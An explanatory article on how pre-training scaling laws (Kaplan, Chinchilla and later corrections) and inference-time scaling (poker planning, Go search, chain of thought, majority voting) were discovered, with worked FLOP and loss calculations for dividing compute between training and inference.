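# Inference-time scaling and pre-training scaling: how each was discovered and how AI labs choose between them

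## Training compute, inference compute and scaling laws

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Training compute is the computation used to build the model before release, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model each time someone gives it a task. More of either tends to improve the model's answers. For most of the past decade, AI labs relied mainly on larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra inference compute.

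### The stages of a model's life

The model is a neural network made of many layers of simple arithmetic, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web collection of 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

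A forward pass is one run of the network over a token. The network turns the token into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by the weights of each layer in turn and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The result is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-word answer is about 700 tokens, so it takes about 700 forward passes, one after the other.

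Pre-training is the first stage and produces a base model. The lab runs the network over a very large text collection and, at each position, compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss measures the prediction error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. A second computation, the backward pass, works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

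The later stages of training are called post-training. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Labs produce reasoning models by using RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When people use a released model, its weights normally stay fixed and the network only runs forward.

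### What training and running cost

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Compute totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100.

A forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for every token it processes or generates. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set out both rules, and researchers still use them.

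The factor of three between the rules comes from the backward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, which is one large multiplication. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size for each layer. The first gives the effect of each weight on the loss, which the training program uses to update the layer. The second gives the effect of the layer's input on the loss, which the program uses to repeat the calculation one layer down. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations to the forward pass's 2N. The bottom layer doesn't need the second multiplication, because there is no layer beneath it to update. *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, checked this by theory and by measurement. It found that the ratio of backward to forward compute can lie anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1, but is close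 to 2:1 for deep networks that process many examples at once.

For example, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

- Training it: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Running it: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

Chinchilla's training run would take about 500 years on one V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at the 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation that Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses in a worked example. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

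Both rules are approximations. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for these models N must count only the active parameters.

RL tokens also take more compute than pre-training tokens, because the model has to generate them before it can train on them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8N FLOPs per token, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, for a total of 10N.

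Finally, 2N leaves out the compute used to look back at earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this extra compute per token as 2 × layers × context length × width of the network. Chinchilla has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so a context of 2,000 tokens adds about 2% to the compute per token. A context of roughly 100,000 tokens doubles it, so 2N is an underestimate for very long chains of thought.

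### One-off costs and recurring costs

Per-task inference compute is the total compute a model uses on one task, including every attempt. It equals 2N times the number of tokens processed. A 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about four million times less than the training run.

Total inference compute, summed over every task a model ever serves, can exceed training compute. Epoch AI, which also distinguishes this total from compute per task, notes that it often does so by a wide margin. Under the two rules, training and total inference compute are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (4.2 trillion for Chinchilla). This threshold matters when a lab divides its budget between training and inference.

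A report that a lab's total inference compute rose tenfold could mean that ten times as many people used the model, or that the model used ten times as much compute on each task. Only more compute per task can improve an answer, and it doesn't have to raise the total by much. If a lab gives ten times the usual compute to one task in a thousand, its total inference compute rises by less than 1%.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes that a better base model improves answers to all future queries for a large up-front cost, while extra inference compute improves only the current answer but can be used where it helps most. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on a deep mathematical problem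 and the normal amount on an intuitive one.

Training a larger model also increases the compute needed for inference. If a lab multiplies its training compute by ten and splits the increase evenly between parameters and data, each grows by a factor of about 3.2. Every token the model processes after training then takes about 3.2 times as much compute.

### Scaling laws and logarithmic charts

A scaling law is a fitted regularity that relates performance to compute, model size or data. Zhao gives the basic form as

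L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants estimated from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the part of the loss above the floor by the same number, 10^α. The exponent is usually small. With α = 0.05, roughly what Kaplan and colleagues measured for pre-training compute, ten times the compute removes about 11% of that part.

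A scaling law is less general than its name suggests. The curve describes one family of experiments, with a particular architecture, data mixture and training recipe, and it can fail when any of these changes. Labs fit the curve to cheap training runs and use it to estimate how well an expensive run will perform before paying for it.

Most published charts of inference-time scaling, meaning better performance from more inference compute per task, plot a test score instead of the loss, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds a fixed amount. On a logarithmic axis each step multiplies by a fixed amount, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at equal distances. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

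score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

and every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. If b is 10, going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, going on to 60% takes 100 times the original amount, and 70% takes 1,000 times. Each equal gain costs a constant multiple of what the lab was already spending.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, made this kind of chart familiar. It plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics exam, against training compute and, separately, against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes. The compute axes had no numbers, but the text reported that o1 scored 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when it made 64 attempts and the most common answer won, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The first gain of nine points therefore took roughly 64 times the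 compute, and the next ten points required about 16 times as much again. The method of choosing an answer changed between those two steps, so the three scores do not lie on one curve.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many readers found charts with a logarithmic compute axis more encouraging than they should have, because a steady climb on such a chart requires exponentially more compute. It also notes that the line must eventually bend, since a score cannot pass 100%. When a model simply makes repeated attempts, the straight stretch typically runs from about 20% to 80%. Two models tested at different amounts of compute are also hard to compare. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the highest-compute setting of OpenAI's o3 used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of the lowest o1 setting, so its higher score did not by itself show that o3 was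 the better model. Showing that requires the whole curve for each model. If a curve shifts to the left, the same score takes a constant factor less compute, while a steeper slope or a higher plateau is a bigger advance.

The warning about reading the axis seems right, but it applies equally to pre-training, where each further step also takes a multiple of the previous budget, as the small exponent above implies. Whether a tenfold increase is expensive depends on the starting cost. For example, an increase from a tenth of a cent brings the cost to one cent.

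### Larger, longer-trained, or given longer to think

"Scaling up" a model can mean increasing its parameters, its training tokens, or the tokens it writes on a task, and people often don't specify which. The table starts with a 70-billion-parameter model that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and writes a 1,000-token answer, then doubles one quantity at a time.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) | Inference compute per task (FLOP) |
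|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Twice the parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Twice the training tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Twice the tokens per task | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Making a model larger increases the compute needed both to train it and to run it, while training it for longer increases only the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this difference with Chinchilla, which they trained with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it used a quarter as much compute to generate each token.

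Giving a model longer to think does not change its weights. Forethought compares training to an employee's years of education and inference compute to the time the employee gets for each piece of work. The comparison is useful, but reasoning models have usually had more of both. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes RL compute, through which a model learns more effective ways to reason, from inference compute, which lets it reason for longer. When a new reasoning model beats its predecessor, either could be the cause, and a single score is not enough to tell which.

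A lab with a limited supply of chips has to split its compute between training and inference. Training improves the model for every later task, while longer reasoning at inference can improve a particular answer but requires extra compute each time. The best split depends on how much of one kind of compute can replace the other and on how many tasks the model will handle.

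## How the pre-training scaling law was found and what it says

To choose between training compute and inference compute, a lab needs to know how much a model will improve with more pre-training compute. Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind worked this out in three studies between 2017 and 2022. Their main finding, that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow, still holds. The advice on how large to make a model changed substantially in 2022, and later researchers found errors in both the OpenAI and DeepMind calculations.

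### Power laws in four domains

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how a neural network's error falls as its training set grows. They tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain, they shuffled a large dataset and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. They trained models of several sizes on each subset and kept the one with the lowest error on data it had not seen. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

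In all four domains, the error followed a power law, falling in proportion to m^−β, where m is the number of training examples. Earlier theory mostly predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were about 0.31 for images, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for language models that predict the next word. Halving the error takes about nine times as much data when β is 0.31 and nearly 40,000 times as much when β is 0.066.

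A better architecture lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network, for example, had almost exactly the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues also found that the power law has limits. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With enough data, its error should reach a floor set by mislabelled examples and real randomness, although none of their real tasks reached it. They advised researchers to compare architectures on small datasets, where experiments need less computing, and then train the best one on more data. For language, they concluded that large improvements would need much more data.

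### The case for very large models

Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to model size and compute. They used the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all later language models, and trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted one power law for each quantity, measured when the other quantities were not holding the model back:

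- parameters: L ∝ N^−0.076
- training tokens: L ∝ D^−0.095
- compute, split in the best way: L ∝ C^−0.050

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. When the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters constant, the loss changed by only a few percent.

The study's most influential result was about how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Larger models reached the same loss after fewer tokens, so the most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They estimated that as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With 1,000 times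 the compute, a lab should therefore train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text.

Labs accordingly built larger models without adding training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Two of the laws in the 2020 paper contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. At that scale, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the small amount of text that the recommended split would use. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out in the paper and suggested that it might mark the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

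### Chinchilla

A simpler explanation is that the recommended split used too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
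- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, because a small model lacks capacity and a large one sees too little text. The lowest points gave a = 0.49.
- **A formula.** They fitted one equation to all the final losses, which gave a = 0.46.

According to all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a lab with 1,000 times the compute should train a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times as much text. This result also nearly removes the contradiction in the 2020 paper. If the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, the data law gives a loss proportional to C^−0.048, almost the same as the compute law's C^−0.050.

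Hoffmann and colleagues compared their recommended model size with Kaplan's at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP. A 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size implied by Kaplan's law. For Gopher's much larger budget, they estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end for Chinchilla, which beat Gopher. They also estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion.

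### The loss formula

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is still the usual starting point for work on pre-training:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

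For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹²:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The loss uses natural logarithms, so 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e^−1.94, or 14%. For a model with Gopher's size and data, the same formula gives a penalty of 0.052 for limited parameters, a penalty of 0.251 for limited data, and a loss of 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lowered the loss by 0.03, but its smaller training set raised it by 0.09.

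### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The best split for a fixed training budget follows from the formula and the rule C = 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the minimum:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Making the model 1% larger removes about α% of the size penalty, and adding 1% more text removes about β% of the data penalty. Both changes add 1% to the compute, so at the best split they must reduce the loss equally. Otherwise the lab could do better by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

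N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half.

Chinchilla does not satisfy this condition under the published constants. The left side is 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046, so the formula predicts that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. The formula is therefore inconsistent with both the model its inventors built and their two other methods.

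In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the mismatch to two mistakes. They recovered 240 of the original training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The team confirmed this second mistake, which also explained why the paper's range for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. A range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

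The table compares the two sets of constants.

| | Published (2022) | Refitted (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss for Chinchilla's size and data | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss for Gopher's size and data | 1.99 | 2.00 |

With the refitted constants, the two sides of the condition are 0.0283 and 0.0275 for Chinchilla, so its split between parameters and tokens was almost exactly right. The best split for its compute under these constants is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum at around 20, whereas the original fit implied about 70. The correction supports the well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It matters more for anyone who used the 2022 constants in further calculations, as some researchers did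 when studying how to divide compute between training and inference. The refitted constants are also uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value.

The formula also predicts how much extra compute lowers the loss. At the best split, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^−0.18 under the refitted constants, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Kaplan's smaller exponent of 0.05 isn't directly comparable, because Kaplan's law has no floor and its exponent applies to the whole loss. Starting from Chinchilla, removing a third of the loss above E lowers the total loss by less than 3%.

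### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan's advice was wrong because of how his team had handled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training works better if the learning rate falls towards zero by the end of the run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to measurements taken early in training.

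*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points to other causes. The researchers reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed the method one step at a time. The exponents below are for RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. A second dataset gave similar values.

| Method | Exponent a in N ∝ C^a |
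|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update.

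Kaplan's team left the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, out of their count of model size. This understated the size of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it made the best size appear to grow faster than it does.

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, more than the smallest models should have seen in their whole training. Those models needed extra text to get through it, so their best token counts were too high, and the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute. Kaplan's fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which made only a few hundred updates before their compute ran out.

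Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached Hoffmann's 0.50 with no decay. This is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least at this scale. Decay still lowered the loss of a given run, but it had little effect on which model size was best.

All of these mistakes distort the results of small models most, and the slope of a scaling law comes from comparing small models with larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations they could not reliably see a scaling law, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to the settings.

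The exponent near one half has held up in larger tests. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a study with models of up to 7 billion parameters, included 292 training runs with transformers and matched Porian's exponent. It also found that the best transformer is smaller when the training texts are longer, because looking back over a long text takes up more of the compute. The ratio of 20 therefore depends on the type of network and the training setup.

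The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) tests a revised version that links the effects of model size and data. On one large set of runs, the revised formula's error in predictions for larger models was about a third of Hoffmann's, although the two formulas were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions.

### From loss to test scores

The scaling law predicts only how well a model guesses the next token of a text, but labs care about whether it can write software or solve equations. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Chinchilla's results are a small example of uneven changes in ability. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

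*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Some results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, rose and then fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's.

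The 39% probably understates how predictable task scores are. It measures how often one simple type of curve fits, so it excludes tasks on which scores stay near chance and then climb steeply, even though an S-shaped curve might describe them well. But a lab whose models are all still on the flat part of an S-shaped curve cannot tell from their scores where the climb will start.

Forecasts made in 2026 do better by modelling each task separately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses compute to predict the probability a model will give to each task's correct answers, then converts this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the method predicted an average score of 0.384 on a collection of tests, and the model scored 0.387. Errors on single tasks can cancel out in an average, though, and the run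 used about 1/500 of Chinchilla's compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss.

The forecasts are most reliable when the training data stays the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted score against loss for models of 14 to 600 million parameters trained on repeated or paraphrased text, and all the models fell on a single curve for each task. Comparisons based on loss can be unreliable when the training data differs. In the 2025 study of 46 tasks, one training collection looked better or worse than another depending on which text was used to measure loss. A lab that keeps its data mixture fixed can therefore forecast its next base model fairly well, at least on tasks where its smaller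 models already score above chance. An outsider comparing two labs' models by their pre-training compute can predict much less. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also reports that post-training can shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute.

### The supply of text

The formula describes training on fresh text, because Hoffmann and colleagues never went through their whole dataset more than once in the experiments behind it. The best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so it increases tenfold when compute increases 100-fold. They estimated that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Training the 1-trillion-parameter model would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in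 2025.

If a lab runs out of fresh text, the data penalty stops shrinking. With only 15 trillion tokens, the data penalty is about 0.03 under the refitted constants, so the loss cannot fall below 1.85 however large the model is. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP would already reach about 1.88. These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, but the trend is clear. With a fixed supply of text, more and more of the compute goes into adding parameters, which lower the loss by less and less.

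Labs can train on the same text several times or have a model paraphrase it. Chinchilla's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. The single curves in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* suggest that when repeated or paraphrased text lowers the loss, test scores improve as usual. They don't show how far repetition can lower the loss before it stops helping. Hoffmann's formula can't be used to predict this either, because it treats every token as new.

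### What the optimum leaves out

"Compute-optimal" refers only to the training budget. The formula gives the same optimum for a model that will answer a thousand questions and one that will answer a trillion, even though running costs matter far more for the second. Many labs therefore train smaller models on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining.

The best model size also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for repeated attempts to Hoffmann's formula and fixed the inference budget, so that a model half the size gets twice as many tries. The best model was then much smaller than Chinchilla's rule implies and trained on much more text. They confirmed this by training models with fewer than 1 billion parameters on more text than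 the rule implies. These models beat the compute-optimal ones at the same inference budget.

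## How inference-time scaling was found, from game search to reasoning models

The pre-training laws predict how much a lab gains by using more compute before release. Researchers found something similar for inference compute in general-purpose language models only in 2024, although those who built game-playing programs had relied on it for decades. Nearly every program that beat top players at chess or Go searched through possible continuations before each move.

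### Planning during a poker hand

For years, poker research teams instead computed a complete strategy in advance, called a blueprint, and their programs looked up moves in it during the game. Noam Brown built poker programs before he worked on OpenAI's o1. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture on the history of reasoning models, he recalls that the annual computer poker competition became a contest to scale up blueprints. In 2015 his team's program, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands.

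Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve one by one. A blueprint, which is a strategy computed before play, therefore groups similar hands and plays every hand in a group the same way. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) added planning during the hand. When play reaches a later round of betting, the program models the rest of the hand in more detail, solves that model and plays the resulting strategy.

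Hidden cards make planning harder than it is in chess, because the best play in one part of the game depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere. In one example, a player who has seen a coin toss can either sell the coin or let the opponent guess how it landed. If heads sells at a profit and tails at a loss, the opponent should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game hasn't changed. To account for this, the planner's calculation gives the opponent the extra option of stopping and collecting the estimated amount they could have won elsewhere.

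Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses than ideal play would against a perfectly chosen opponent. The table lists it for three simplified games, in thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand. The coarse blueprints had 200 buckets, and the fine ones had 30,000 in the flop games and 20,000 in the turn game.

| Game | Coarse blueprint | Coarse, with planning | Fine blueprint | Fine, with planning |
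|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Planning cut exploitability by a factor of about five to nine. In the flop games, this was nearly as good as having 150 times as many buckets, and in the turn game it was far better than having 100 times as many. The number of buckets measures the blueprint's detail, not its training compute, so these figures don't show how much training compute planning can replace. But a simpler planning method that ignored the opponent's other options raised the exploitability of the fine blueprint in large flop hold'em from 41 to 397.

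Libratus, a program that used these techniques, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, as Brown describes in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*.

### Go with and without search

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero in October of the same year. The program learned Go by playing against itself, and it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it chooses a move:

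1. A neural network reads the position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program simulates a line of play. At each step it favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the program has rarely tried.
3. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The program adds this value to the running average of every move that led there.
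4. After many simulations, the program generally plays the move it has tried most often.

This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it play its highest-probability move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program reached 5,185 with five seconds per move. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, or odds of three to one. These odds multiply with each further 200 points, so the 2,130-point difference implies odds of more than 50,000 to one. Without search, the network was also weaker than the version that had played Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

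AlphaGo Zero depended on search more than the comparison shows, because training adjusted its network to match the move probabilities that search produced. Even the network playing alone had therefore learned from search. Jones later found that playing strength in the board game Hex rises predictably with both model size and the amount of search.

Neither method transferred easily to language. Tree search needs a fixed set of legal moves and a clear winner, and it doesn't work for poker, as Brown points out in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. In February 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he said that the inference compute of language models was "still fixed", and that finding a general way to use more of it would unlock a lot of potential.

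### Chain of thought

Researchers had already found part of such a method. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues changed only the prompt. People usually showed a model what to do by putting several example questions and answers before the real question. Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight examples that also showed the working before each answer. One test question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when given worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

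A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation a model can do before it produces the next token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later forward passes can build on it, so a longer answer allows a longer calculation.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain depended heavily on the size of the model:

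| PaLM model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. A chain of thought also helped little or not at all on easy problems. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1% on one-step arithmetic problems with or without one.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens alone were responsible for the improvement. When they prompted LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, to write a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). At least for these models, extra inference compute helped only when the model used it to write useful intermediate steps.

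Chain-of-thought prompting made answers longer, but it gave users no reliable way to keep raising accuracy by using more compute, because the model stopped after a few sentences of reasoning.

### Majority voting

A simple way to use more compute at inference is to ask the same question many times and take the most common final answer. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues did this with Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the largest Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a vote over 64 answers. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to split the vote.

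Voting also adds to the gain from a chain of thought. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) tested PaLM on GSM8K without worked examples. PaLM scored 12.5% when it answered directly, 43.0% when it reasoned step by step, and 70.1% with a vote over 40 such step-by-step attempts.

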